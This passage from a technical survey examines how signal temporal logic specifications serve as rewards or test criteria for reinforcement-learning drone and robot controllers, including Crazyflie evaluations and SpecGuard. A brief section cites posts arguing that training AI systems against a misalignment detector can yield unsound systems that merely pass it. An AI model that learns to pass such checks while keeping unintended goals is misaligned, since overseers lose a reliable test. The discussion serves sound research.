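| Altitude margin (m) | 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Reward | −0.018 | −0.135 | −0.368 | −1.649 | −0.135 |

The rewards for the flight with the dip sum to −2.305, and the soft minimum is $-\log 2.305 = -0.835$, compared with a true minimum of −0.5. The dip at second 3 accounts for more than 70 per cent of the total. The steady flight at 11 metres earns −0.368 at each step, or −1.839 in total, so training now favours it over the flight with the dip. With plain margins as rewards, the flight with the dip had the higher total, 8.5 to 5.

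Under the "eventually" reward, hovering just outside the waypoint also no longer earns more than reaching it. The drone that arrives at second 3 earns 3.22, and the one that stops at 5.5 metres earns 1.58.

The exponential rewards also keep penalising low flight after the first violation. Under the true minimum, once a drone has dipped to 9.5 metres, flying the rest of the way at 9.6 does not lower its score. The exponential reward subtracts about another 1.5 for each further low sample, so climbing still improves the total.

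With $\beta = 1$ the approximation can still rank flights wrongly. A drone that holds 10.1 metres for all five samples satisfies the requirement but earns −4.52, less than the −1.72 earned by a drone that flies at 14 metres and violates the requirement by dipping once to 9.5. The bounds on the soft minimum rule out such a mistake when the robustness of the two flights differs by more than $\frac{\log n}{\beta}$. Here the difference is 0.6 and $\log 5$ is 1.61, so any $\beta$ above 2.7 is enough.

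Longer flights need a larger $\beta$. A ten-minute flight at 50 samples a second has 30,000 samples, and ranking flights correctly when they differ by half a metre requires a $\beta$ of about 20.6. The penalty is then nearly 900 million for a sample 1 metre below the limit and about a billionth for a sample 1 metre above it. Aksaray and colleagues acknowledge that a large $\beta$ slows learning because it raises the largest reward. A designer can avoid such extremes by passing the margin through an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), as the drone controller SpecGuard does, but the sum then no longer approximates a minimum.

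### What averaging changes

The argument for dropping the logarithm works for a single flight. But a learner in an uncertain world maximises an average over many flights, and taking the logarithm before averaging can change which policy is best. Aksaray and colleagues treat the two problems as equivalent in their proof. They conclude that the learned policy's expected robustness is at most about $\frac{\log n}{\beta}$ below the best possible, which is negligible for large $\beta$. The bound holds when each policy's outcome is certain, but not in general.

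Suppose the task is to reach a region at some point during the flight. One policy achieves a robustness of +0.5 on every flight. Another achieves +10 on one flight in twenty and −1 on the rest, an average of −0.45. If we count only the best moment of each flight and set $\beta = 1$, the first policy earns an average reward of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$. The second earns about 1,100, because $e^{10}$ is large enough to outweigh all the failures. The learner therefore picks a policy that fails on 95 per cent of flights, and raising $\beta$ makes the preference stronger.

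For "always", the exponential has the opposite effect. One deep violation reduces the total reward by more than many comfortable flights can add, so the learner becomes cautious. In the earlier choice between +0.5 on every flight and +10 on one flight in five with −1 on the rest, the gamble had the higher average robustness, but the reliable policy has the higher average exponential reward. An engineer would probably welcome that, but the method was meant to approximate a different objective.

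Aksaray and colleagues also define a version meant to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. It replaces the robustness at each step with 1 if the inner formula holds and 0 otherwise. The exponential then takes only two values, so the learner receives a fixed reward for each step that satisfies the inner formula and a lower fixed reward for each step that does not. It therefore maximises the expected number of satisfying steps, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose an "always" requirement covers ten steps. A policy that is certain to fail at exactly one step satisfies nine, while a policy with an even chance of satisfying all ten or none satisfies five on average. The learner prefers the first policy, which never satisfies the formula, to the second, which satisfies it half the time.

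### Results on a grid

Aksaray and colleagues tested both versions on small grids, where each intended move succeeded with probability 0.93. They used $\beta = 50$ and a discount factor of 0.9999.

In the first task, the agent had seven steps to reach a corner region of a 6 by 6 grid. After 1,700 training runs, which took about a minute, the probability version satisfied the formula on 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test runs, with an average robustness of 0.523. The robustness version satisfied it on all of them, with an average of 1.497. Its average was higher because it rewarded the agent for going to the deepest cell of the region, where the margin is 1.5, while the probability version gave no extra reward for going past the edge.

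The second task used the 4 by 4 grid and its 676 sequences. At every point over twelve steps, the agent had to visit each of two neighbouring cells within the next two steps. After 2,000 training runs, the robustness version satisfied the formula on 93.6 per cent of 500 test runs and the probability version on 73.2 per cent. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. A sequence that almost alternates between the two cells has a higher robustness than one that wanders elsewhere, so the reward rises as the learner gets closer. When the reward can only be 0 or 1, the learner has to search more or less at random until it succeeds.

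*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, found an even larger gap. Its method kept the maximum instead of approximating it, and included the time remaining. The modified Q-learning update moves each entry towards the larger of the present robustness and the best later value. On a similar task with two regions, after 1,200 training runs, the robustness version satisfied the formula on every test run and the probability version on none. The 2016 method changes only the state and the reward, so it has the practical advantage of working with an unmodified learning algorithm.

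These are small problems with a few dozen cells and slow decisions. They show that graded feedback helps when success is rare, but they provide little evidence about flight, where both the history and $\beta$ would have to be far larger.

### Rewards from short windows

In *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019), Balakrishnan and Deshmukh proposed a way to avoid storing the history in the state. They also objected to using the robustness of a whole training run as the reward, because it gives every state in the run the same credit or blame.

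Their method cuts the run into short windows. Once a window is complete, the learner assigns a reward to each step in it. For a formula of the form "always $\varphi$", the reward at step $t$ is the robustness of $\varphi$ from $t$ to the end of the window. Rewards are therefore delayed by at most the length of one window.

Suppose the drone must always be due to come within 5 metres of a waypoint in the next two seconds, and the window is the five-sample flight:

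| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance margin (m) | −15 | −7 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Reward: best margin in the next two seconds | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The drone that arrives at second 3 now also receives a reward for the two steps before its arrival, and its rewards sum to 0. The drone that hovers at 5.5 metres receives a total of −3, so training favours arriving.

For a plain "always above 10 metres", however, the inner formula is only a comparison, and its robustness is the altitude margin at that moment. The rewards are 4, 2, 1, −0.5 and 2, so the flight with the dip again has a higher total than the steady one. The windows help with the inner temporal operators, but the outer "always" is still replaced by an ordinary sum.

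Balakrishnan and Deshmukh tried the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The usual reward is 1 for each step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre. A policy can earn this while the cart slowly drifts, if the run ends before the cart reaches the edge. Their formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees and the cart within 0.5 units, and the cart must repeatedly slow almost to a stop. Early in training, the learner using this formula with windows of 15 steps balanced the pole for longer than one with the usual reward.

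The second task was to fly a quadcopter to a random goal by commanding its four motors 200 times a second. The formula was

$$G\big(F_{[0,5]}\,(\text{distance to goal} \le 0.05) \;\wedge\; \text{rotation rate} \le 5^\circ/\text{s}\big),$$

with distance in metres and time in seconds. The comparison was with a hand-tuned reward that penalises distance, tilt, rotation and speed. Using PPO, the learner with the STL reward improved faster and reached a higher normalised reward.

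This result is weaker evidence than it appears. Each learner's curve shows its own reward, rescaled because the two rewards differ greatly in size, so the curves do not show which policy reaches the goal or satisfies the formula more often. The window also had only 100 steps, which is half a second at this rate, while the formula allows five seconds. The reward therefore encourages the drone to get close to the goal as soon as possible rather than to meet the deadline. For example, a drone that is 2 metres away and on course to arrive in three seconds gets a negative reward, although it is meeting the requirement.

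The formula also mixes distances with rotation rates, and Balakrishnan and Deshmukh warn that such differences in scale can make training erratic. When a drone is 1 metre from the goal, its distance margin is −0.95, and its rotation rate affects the score only if the rotation margin is lower still. This happens above 5.95 degrees per second if the software measures rotation in degrees, but only above about 59 degrees per second if it uses radians.

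### Singh and Saha's semantics

When the smallest margin determines the score, improving any other margin does not change it. This is called shadowing. In *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Singh and Saha designed a new set of robustness rules to avoid shadowing. They extended this work in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (2025).

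They start from an identity for the smaller of two numbers: $\min(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{2}\big(x_1 + x_2 - |x_1 - x_2|\big)$. For $n$ margins, they add up all the values, subtract a penalty for the gap $\delta$ between the largest and the smallest, and divide by $n$:

$$\text{AND}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\sum_i x_i - \delta\,\mathrm{erf}(\mu\delta)}{n}$$

The error function erf rises smoothly from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so small gaps incur almost no penalty and large gaps incur nearly the full penalty. Singh and Saha set $\mu$ to 0.3. They compute $\delta$ with a soft maximum and minimum, both with a sharpness of 300, to keep the score smooth. "Always" applies the same formula to the margins at successive moments, while "or" and "eventually" add the penalty instead of subtracting it. They call the result smoothened-summation-subtraction, or SSS.

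Margins of 1, 1 and 3 and margins of 1, 1 and 1.5 both have an ordinary minimum of 1, but SSS gives 1.26 for the first set and 1.14 for the second. The score always lies between the minimum and the average. Singh and Saha also prove that when all margins are equal, raising any one of them raises the score. When the margins are far apart, raising one can lower the score. Margins of 0 and 2 score 0.40, but margins of 0 and 4 score 0.18, because the penalty grows faster than the sum.

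SSS gives up the link between the sign of the score and the verdict. The altitude margins of the five-sample flight give

$$\frac{8.5 - 4.5 \times \mathrm{erf}(1.35)}{5} = 0.85,$$

although the flight violates the requirement. Singh and Saha argue that a reward does not need the correct sign. A learner may find good behaviour by pursuing a specification that it can never fully satisfy, and it will then see only negative scores. That is true, but the order of the scores matters too, and SSS can get it wrong. A flight that holds 10.5 metres satisfies the requirement and scores 0.5, less than the flight with the dip.

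The problem gets worse over longer intervals, because the formula divides the penalty by the number of samples. Suppose a drone must always stay above 10 metres, but flies at 14 metres for 99 samples and dips to 9.5 metres for one. SSS gives 3.91, while the average margin is 3.96 and the true minimum is −0.5. Over long intervals, "always above 10 metres" becomes almost the same as "well above 10 metres on average".

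Singh and Saha compute the score at each step over the most recent part of the run and give it to soft actor-critic, another common training algorithm. They tested it on six simulated robots that have to move forward without falling or bending too far. None of the robots flies; drones appear only as future work. The specification for the one-legged Hopper is typical:

$$F_{[0,15]}\,(v > 0.5) \;\wedge\; G_{[0,20]}\,(z > 0.7 \wedge |a| < 1)$$

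Here $v$ is the speed, $z$ the height and $a$ an angle of the body, and the intervals are measured in time steps. The table compares SSS with ordinary robustness and three alternatives. One alternative is the exponential soft minimum with $\beta = 1$, and the other two combine the margins using different kinds of average. For each method, the table gives average distances over 100 test runs and the number of runs that met the safety part of the formula.

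| Robot | Distance: ordinary robustness | Distance: best of the three alternatives | Distance: SSS | Safe runs: ordinary robustness | Safe runs: SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 471.3 | 541.9 | no safety part | no safety part |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 | 99 | 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 | 99 | 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 100 | 99 |
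| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 99 | 100 |

SSS covered the greatest distance on every robot with almost no loss of safety. On the Hopper, this is because SSS continues to reward higher speeds. Ordinary robustness gives no extra reward for a speed above 1.5, since the Hopper's angle margin can never exceed 1.

But the formula only requires the Hopper's speed to exceed 0.5 at some point in each interval, while distance measures progress toward the benchmark's own goal of moving as fast as possible. Measured by average ordinary robustness, SSS did no better than ordinary robustness on three other legged robots: 0.30 against 0.32 for the Ant, 0.59 against 0.71 for the Walker and 0.27 against 0.28 for the Humanoid. The extra speed might be welcome in a racing drone, but for a delivery drone that already meets its speed requirement, it would be a side effect of the reward.

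The comparison also has weaknesses. Singh and Saha tuned the SSS settings on the Hopper but took the settings for the alternatives from earlier papers. With $\beta = 1$ and 21 samples, the soft minimum can be wrong by up to 3, several times the Hopper's safety margins, so a larger $\beta$ might have done better. The 2025 paper gives two different distances for the HalfCheetah after a million training steps, 542 in the main comparison and 416 in a test of longer training.

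Singh and Saha also changed the Hopper's progress threshold. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the distance from 15.9 to 20.7, but with a threshold of 1 or 2, the robot failed the safety requirement on all 100 runs. They explain that the higher threshold forces it to jump too fast and fall. However, the robot ended these runs slightly behind its starting point, which suggests that it fell almost at once. If a run ends when the robot falls, an early fall also stops the negative rewards, the same problem that led Eschmann and colleagues to add a constant for staying in the air.

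### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

All the methods so far replace the score for the whole flight with a different sum, and each can change which policy is best. A designer can instead keep the original reward and add extra rewards to guide the learner, but the learner may collect these and ignore the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start.

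Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which hints are safe. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem states that this leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof is short. Over a flight through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

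$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is zero in the final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In an endless flight with bounded potentials, discounting makes the final term vanish as well. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the extra reward shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy stays the best, and a nearly optimal one stays equally close to it.

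Without the condition on the final state, shaping rewards can give a higher total to a flight that fails. Suppose the potential is the negative of the distance to the waypoint, with no discounting. The drone at distances of 20, 12, 7, 4 and 6 metres collects shaping rewards of 8, 5, 3 and −2, a total of 14. The drone that stops at 5.5 metres collects 14.5, even though it never arrives. Setting the potential to zero when the flight ends adds a last reward of 6 for the first drone and 5.5 for the second. Both totals are then 20, so only the original reward distinguishes the two flights.

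*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that the theorem keeps the set of best policies the same under arbitrary transition dynamics, so the designer does not need a model of the wind or the motors. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other extra reward can make a worse policy look best in some decision process unless the designer makes further assumptions about the process. Riding in circles is an example. A potential-based reward would have subtracted on the way out what it added on the way in.

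Wiewiora (2011) shows that for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect on the updates as initializing the Q-table with the potentials. Shaping thus gives the learner a head start, and it helps most when the potential is close to the return that the best policy would achieve from each state. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent has to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential estimates the remaining cost from the number of flags collected.

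None of the three STL methods has this form, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the policies they produce. Aksaray and colleagues' exponential rewards depend only on the present window, so a drone collects them again each time it returns to the same states. The same is true of the window rewards and of SSS. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh use the term "reward shaping" in their title, but they distinguish their method from potential-based shaping because they design the reward itself rather than adding to an existing one.

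It does show how to turn a final robustness score into feedback at each step without changing the best policy. For "always above 10 metres", the potential can be the lowest margin so far, provided that the learner's state includes it. In the five-sample flight, the potential is 4, 2, 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Without discounting, the learner receives the changes in potential as rewards of −2, −1, −1.5 and 0. At the end it receives the robustness of −0.5, plus 0.5 as the potential returns to zero. The rewards total −4.5, which is the robustness minus the starting potential of 4, and the learner is penalised for the dip when it happens.

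The upper bound from an online monitor could also serve as a potential, again as long as the state contains everything the bound depends on, but it would still give no reward for approaching the waypoint. Shaping also doesn't fix flaws in the original objective. If maximising average robustness favours a policy that succeeds by a wide margin on one flight in five, it will still do so after shaping.

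## Crazyflie attitude controllers: temporal logic as a test, not a reward

A designer can also write the reward by hand and use temporal logic only to grade the trained policies. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *A Few Lessons Learned in Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, did this for a simulated Crazyflie. The paper is a conference version of the Crazyflie study cited earlier, by researchers at Uber and École polytechnique.

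### The task and the reward

Every 0.03 seconds, the policy sets the roll, pitch and yaw commands that determine the differences between the rotor speeds. A separate PID controller holds the altitude. The paper calls this attitude control, but the targets are rates of rotation, so the policy has the same role as the rate controller in PX4.

A training flight lasts one second. The commanded rate on each axis stays at a random value of up to 0.6 radians per second (about 34 degrees per second) for part of that time, then returns to zero. At each step the learner receives

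$$r = -\min\left(1,\; \frac{\lVert \Omega^* - \Omega \rVert}{3\,\Omega_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ contains the three actual turn rates, $\Omega^*$ the three commanded ones, and $\Omega_{\max}$ is the highest rate the quadcopter should reach. The reward is 0 when the aircraft turns exactly as commanded, and it falls in proportion to the error until it reaches −1. It contains no separate term for overshoot, settling or speed of response.

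### Three properties and an extended logic

A test flight lasts 20 seconds, during which the command steps through about 30 constant levels, or plateaus. The monitor grades each plateau that lasts at least half a second. If $q$ is the new command, $x$ the actual rate and $\Delta$ the size of the step from the old command to the new one, the three properties are:

- **Overshoot.** For the first quarter of a second, $x$ must not go past $q$ by more than 10 per cent of the step. For an upward step, this means $\max_{[0,\,0.25]}(x - q) < 0.1\,\Delta$.
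- **Offset.** For the next quarter of a second, $x$ must stay within 5 per cent of the step: $\max_{[0.25,\,0.5]}|x - q| < 0.05\,\Delta$.
- **Rise time.** At some moment in the half second, $x$ must come within 5 per cent of the command itself: $|x - q| < 0.05\,|q|$. The rise time is the first such moment.

Suppose the command jumps from −0.1 to 0.1 radians per second, a step of 0.2. The actual rate must stay below 0.12 for the first quarter of a second and between 0.09 and 0.11 for the next quarter. To count as having risen, it must also enter the narrower band from 0.095 to 0.105. A rate that climbed to 0.092 and levelled off there would pass the offset requirement but fail the rise time requirement.

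Standard STL cannot state these properties directly. Its predicates compare signals with constants, whereas these limits depend on the size of each step, which varies during the flight. Bernini and colleagues therefore used an extension of STL in which formulas can return numbers as well as verdicts. It adds four operators:

- $\mathrm{On}_{[a,b]}\,\mathrm{Max}$ and $\mathrm{On}_{[a,b]}\,\mathrm{Min}$ return the highest and lowest value of a signal over an interval. A command counts as steady if the two differ by less than 0.005 over the next half second.
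- $D_a$ returns the value of a signal at another time. Subtracting the command 0.01 seconds ago from the present one gives the step.
- "If … then … else" chooses between two values, so that the step is zero when no new plateau begins.
- A modified "until" returns the value of a quantity when a condition first becomes true. Applied to the clock, it gives the rise time.

Other common engineering properties need similar additions. For example, Ghorbel and Prabhu note that standard STL cannot specify oscillation without an extra operator, such as one that stores a signal's value for later comparison.

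The printed formulas contain a sign error. They define the step as the new command minus the old one, which is negative when the command drops. The offset property would then require a distance to be smaller than a negative number, so every downward step would fail. The best policies pass this property on more than 98 per cent of plateaus, so the monitoring program must have used the absolute value of the step.

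The half-second condition also limits what the test covers. Bernini and colleagues define easy, medium and hard commands, but only the easy ones stay constant for longer than half a second. For the medium and hard ones, the "if" part of each formula is practically never true, so the formula holds however badly the aircraft flies. About 30 plateaus in 20 seconds matches the easy class, in which commands stay below 0.2 radians per second.

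### Grading 7,200 checkpoints

The team trained 240 configurations, one for each combination of four learning algorithms, twenty network sizes and three sets of observations. The algorithms were PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), DDPG and TD3. The networks had one to four layers of 4 to 64 neurons each. The smallest observation set contained only the three turn-rate errors, the next added the turn rates, and the largest also added the thrust.

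The team trained each configuration for three million iterations and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the current policy) every 100,000. They tested each of the 7,200 checkpoints on 100 simulated flights, which totaled about 4,000 hours of flight time. Evaluating one checkpoint took about 45 minutes, so evaluation took about 5,400 hours of computing time in all, compared with about 1,200 processor hours for training.

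For comparison, the team tested two conventional PID controllers, one with the settings of the Crazyflie's own controller and a more reactive one that they designed. The table gives the percentage of plateaus that satisfied each property. The last column gives the worst overshoot in each flight, averaged over the flights.

| Controller | Rise time passed | Offset passed | Overshoot passed | Average rise time (s) | Worst overshoot (% of step) |
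|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 97.4 | 99.5 | 96.6 | 0.08 | 6.2 |
| DDPG | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 0.08 | 3.9 |
| PPO | 97.0 | 97.3 | 92.0 | 0.08 | 11.9 |
| TD3 | 96.7 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 0.09 | 20.1 |
| Reactive PID | 70.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Crazyflie PID | 7.7 | 3.4 | 94.9 | 0.33 | 50.6 |

The SAC policy satisfied all three properties on at least 93 per cent of plateaus, while the reactive PID did so on at most 0.5 per cent. Most of that gap arises because the PID is slow. It takes 0.41 seconds on average to reach the target, but the offset property requires it to be there after 0.25 seconds, so its slowness is penalised twice. Slowness also explains its perfect overshoot score, because the monitor checks for overshoot only in the first 0.25 seconds, usually before the PID has reached the target.

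A better-tuned PID might have done much better. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually optimise a learned controller for the exact task but tune the conventional one by hand. They compared a learned quadcopter controller with a conventional geometric one, which they tuned by automatic search on the same reward. After they evened out this and other advantages, the performance gap was much smaller than earlier papers had reported. The learned controller responded better to sudden changes, while the geometric one had a smaller steady-state error.

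The simulation also makes fast responses easier than they would be on the real aircraft, because rotor speed in the Crazyflie model follows the command immediately. The real motors lag by about 0.15 seconds, nearly twice the policies' average rise time. Bernini and colleagues did not fly any of their policies on hardware.

The percentages are calculated per plateau, but the specification applies an "always" operator to each property over the whole flight. If failures were independent, a policy that passes the overshoot property on 96.6 per cent of plateaus would pass it on all 30 in only about 35 per cent of flights.

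### Wind and a weak motor

The team then tested the controllers in gusts of up to 10 metres per second, modelled as smooth rises and falls in wind speed like those used in aircraft certification. In a separate test, motor 1 could lose up to 20 per cent of its maximum power at the start of any plateau. The team also trained new policies under each condition. The policies for a weak motor received the power limit as input, and those for wind received the gust's maximum strength and direction as well as the aircraft's velocity.

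| Test condition | Controller | Rise time passed (%) | Offset passed (%) | Overshoot passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gusts | SAC, trained without gusts | 98.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Gusts | SAC, trained with gusts | 97.7 | 89.6 | 93.0 |
| Gusts | Reactive PID | 70.3 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Weak motor | SAC, trained with full power | 94.2 | 81.6 | 92.9 |
| Weak motor | SAC, trained with power losses | 90.9 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
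| Weak motor | Reactive PID | 58.2 | 2.9 | 94.0 |

Gusts barely affected the policy trained without them. Two of its scores in gusts are higher than those of the SAC policy in the first table, probably because it is a different network. Another SAC policy in the paper scored 98.9, 98.0 and 98.6 in still air. If this is the policy tested in gusts, they lowered its score on each property by less than one percentage point.

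Bernini and colleagues also report "very little degradation" with a weak motor, which seems inconsistent with their figures. The SAC policy failed the offset property on 18 per cent of plateaus, and its worst overshoot in a flight averaged 81 per cent of the step, compared with 58 per cent for the reactive PID.

Training under the difficult conditions made the SAC policies worse at handling them. Bernini and colleagues found this counterintuitive and left it for future work. They suggest that ordinary training, which starts from a wide range of states, already covers many of the situations that a gust or a weak motor produces. They also warn that maximising the average reward may be a poor objective when some training flights are much harder than others.

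The additional observations may also explain part of the result. Even in normal conditions, the best SAC policy with seven observations passed the offset property less often than the best one with three (94.6 against 98.0 per cent). Training for wind added seven more observations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of harder training flights from that of a larger input. A policy trained in gusts that observed only the three errors would have helped to separate the two effects.

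### Spikes

The learned policies respond fast and settle close to the target, but their turn rates show brief spikes. The team could not remove these with any of the four algorithms, and says the spikes made the last 5 per cent of performance very hard to gain. Only nine of about 5,000 controllers met the specifications.

Bernini and colleagues attribute the spikes to spurious correlations in fully connected networks, where every input can affect every output. If yaw error and pitch command happened to change together in the training data, a change in yaw error can disturb the pitch command even when the pitch rate needs no correction. They therefore recommend giving the policy few observations. They also think SAC did well because it rewards some randomness in the policy's actions, which may weaken accidental links, but they say this still needs confirmation. The results only partly fit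 the correlation explanation, because more inputs did not consistently mean more overshoot. With three, six and seven observations, the best SAC policies passed the overshoot property on 98.6, 94.8 and 97.8 per cent of plateaus.

Another possible explanation is that the reward function gives only a small penalty for a short spike. A policy that reaches the target one control interval late has an error of a full step for 0.03 seconds. One that overshoots by 20 per cent for the same time has a fifth of that error and loses a fifth as much reward. If a sharper response arrives one interval earlier but causes such a spike, the learner gains reward by choosing it, even though the spike violates the overshoot property.

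The reward also barely penalizes imprecision after small steps. For a step of 0.02 radians per second, the offset property allows an error of 0.001. If $\Omega_{\max}$ is 0.6, twice that error incurs about a thousandth of the largest possible penalty. One way to discourage spikes would be to penalize abrupt changes. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) develops a training method for smooth control.

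### Why the team kept the logic out of training

Bernini and colleagues knew of work that used STL in training, including Aksaray and colleagues' Q-learning method, but they applied it after training because they wanted to compare many configurations and needed a rigorous measure of performance. Using a fixed reward and a separate test suits that purpose because every policy learns from the same signal and the team can compare them all on the same three properties.

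Their monitors would also have been awkward to use as rewards. The verdict on a plateau depends on the next half second of flight, or about 17 control steps. The monitors were also slow, taking about 27 seconds to evaluate a 20-second flight. If each training iteration is one control step, training one configuration covers 25 hours of flight. Evaluating all of it at that speed would take almost 34 hours, compared with 3 to 8 hours for the training itself.

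The team nevertheless called STL-based rewards their "immediate next step", starting with the most promising networks. They hoped this would also improve training for wind and motor failures.

### Selecting by the test

The main argument for a separate test is that a learner cannot exploit a score that is not used in its training. The three Crazyflie properties leave several gaps that a learner could exploit. They do not limit the error after the first half second of a plateau, and an aircraft can lurch the wrong way in the first quarter of a second without violating the overshoot property. Training only on these properties would not discourage either fault, whereas the hand-written reward discourages both because it penalises the error at every moment.

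*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language-model agents by reinforcement learning, warns that the training score can rise while accuracy falls, and that only a separate test reveals this.

*validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post about testing whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended, uses a calculation to show how checking systems with a test differs from training them to pass it. Suppose one system in ten is sound, and a test passes 90 per cent of the sound systems and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. If a developer keeps training new systems until one passes, there is a 50 per cent chance that the passing system is sound. If the developer instead trains the systems to pass, and an unsound system needs only a small change to do so, the chance is probably still about one in ten.

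A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training on a test can still be worthwhile if it produces enough additional sound systems to make up for weakening the test. This argument has some force for the Crazyflie, because so few controllers complied. A reward closer to the three properties might have produced many more, but the team would then have needed a different test.

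Bernini and colleagues did not train on the test, but they selected checkpoints by their scores on its three properties and reported those same scores as the results. The highest of thousands of noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. With 3,000 plateaus per checkpoint and a true pass rate of 96 per cent, chance alone moves a score by about 0.36 percentage points. If all 7,200 checkpoints were equally good, the highest score would still be about 1.4 points too high. The real error could be larger if failures cluster in particular flights, or smaller because only some checkpoints were close to the best. Luck on this scale cannot explain a lead of 27 points over the reactive PID on rise time, but it could account for most of the difference between SAC and DDPG.

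Choosing the best checkpoint has changed method rankings in other work. In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on household tasks, with 100 trials for each of about 20 checkpoints. Among methods with repeated training runs, which one came first at moving a plate depended on whether they used each run's best checkpoint or the average of its last five. They report the averages, because picking the best checkpoint would mean using the test trials to choose the policy.

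Always taking the last checkpoint doesn't work well either, because policies often get worse during training and then recover. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that common ways of choosing a policy can miss the best one by a considerable margin, and they recommend a separate validation stage.

The Crazyflie team could have chosen the finalists on one set of flights and reported their scores on a new set. Retesting all nine compliant controllers at 45 minutes each would have taken less than seven hours. New flights would correct for luck, but not for gaps in the properties. A policy whose spikes come later in a plateau would still score higher than one whose spikes come mostly in the first half second, regardless of the number of new flights.

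## SpecGuard: twelve autopilot requirements turned into a reward

*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) builds its entire reward from STL requirements, whereas Bernini and colleagues used temporal logic only for testing. SpecGuard is a learned controller for drones and ground rovers whose sensors are under attack, for example by fake GPS signals. One version takes over from the normal controller when an attack detector raises an alarm, and another controls the vehicle throughout the mission. In both cases the vehicle should finish its mission without hitting anything, leaving its permitted area or breaking its altitude and speed limits.

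To build the reward, an engineer writes each requirement as an STL formula by hand, then finds an existing autopilot function that measures the quantity in that formula. During training, a sigmoid turns each measurement into a score, and the learner receives the sum of the scores at every step.

### From autopilot settings to formulas

PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, store many limits as settings, such as the minimum distance from obstacles. Dash and colleagues took twelve requirements from these autopilots and wrote each using the same three parts, a temporal operator, a quantity to measure and a threshold. For "avoid collisions", the operator is "always", the quantity is the distance to the nearest obstacle and the threshold is 5 metres. The formula forbids coming within 5 metres of an obstacle, which Dash and colleagues consider more robust than checking whether a collision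 has happened.

They then searched the autopilots' documentation for functions that measure each quantity. PX4's collision-prevention code has `obstacle_distance`, and ArduPilot's rover software has an equivalent, `get_proximity`. An engineer who moves SpecGuard to a different autopilot can keep the requirement and replace only the function.

The twelve requirements for the PX4 drone are:

| Requirement | STL formula | PX4 setting |
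|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | $G$ (obstacle distance > 5 m) | `CP_DIST` |
| Stay within a boundary | $G$ (deviation < 10 m) | `NAV_MC_POS_TH` |
| Keep above a minimum altitude | $G$ (altitude > 10 m) | `NAV_MIN_LTR_ALT` |
| Keep below a maximum altitude | $G$ (altitude < 20 m) | `MIS_TAKEOFF_ALT` |
| Navigate through waypoints | $F_{[t_i,t_j]}$ (distance to waypoint < 5 m) | `CMD_NAV_WAYPOINT` |
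| Keep a distance from obstacles | $G$ (obstacle distance > 5 m) | `CP_DIST` |
| Keep above a minimum speed | $G$ (horizontal speed > 5 m/s) | `MPC_XY_VEL_MIN` |
| Keep below a maximum speed | $G$ (horizontal speed < 12 m/s) | `MPC_XY_VEL_MAX` |
| Land gently | $G_{[t_i,t_j]}$ (vertical speed ≤ 0.5 m/s) | `MPC_LAND_SPEED` |
| Take off fast enough | $G_{[t_i,t_j]}$ (take-off speed ≥ 2 m/s) | `MPC_TKO_SPEED` |
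| Stay within the loiter radius | $G$ (distance from loiter point < 8 m) | `NAV_MC_ALT_RADIUS` |
| Stay inside the geofence (50 m horizontally, 10 m vertically) | $G$ (distance to fence > 1 m) | `GF_MAX_HOR_DIST`, `GF_MAX_VER_DIST` |

Only seven of these requirements apply to a rover, which has no altitude, take-off, landing or loiter limits. Dash and colleagues class the collision, boundary and geofence requirements as critical, because violating them can cause a crash or end the mission.

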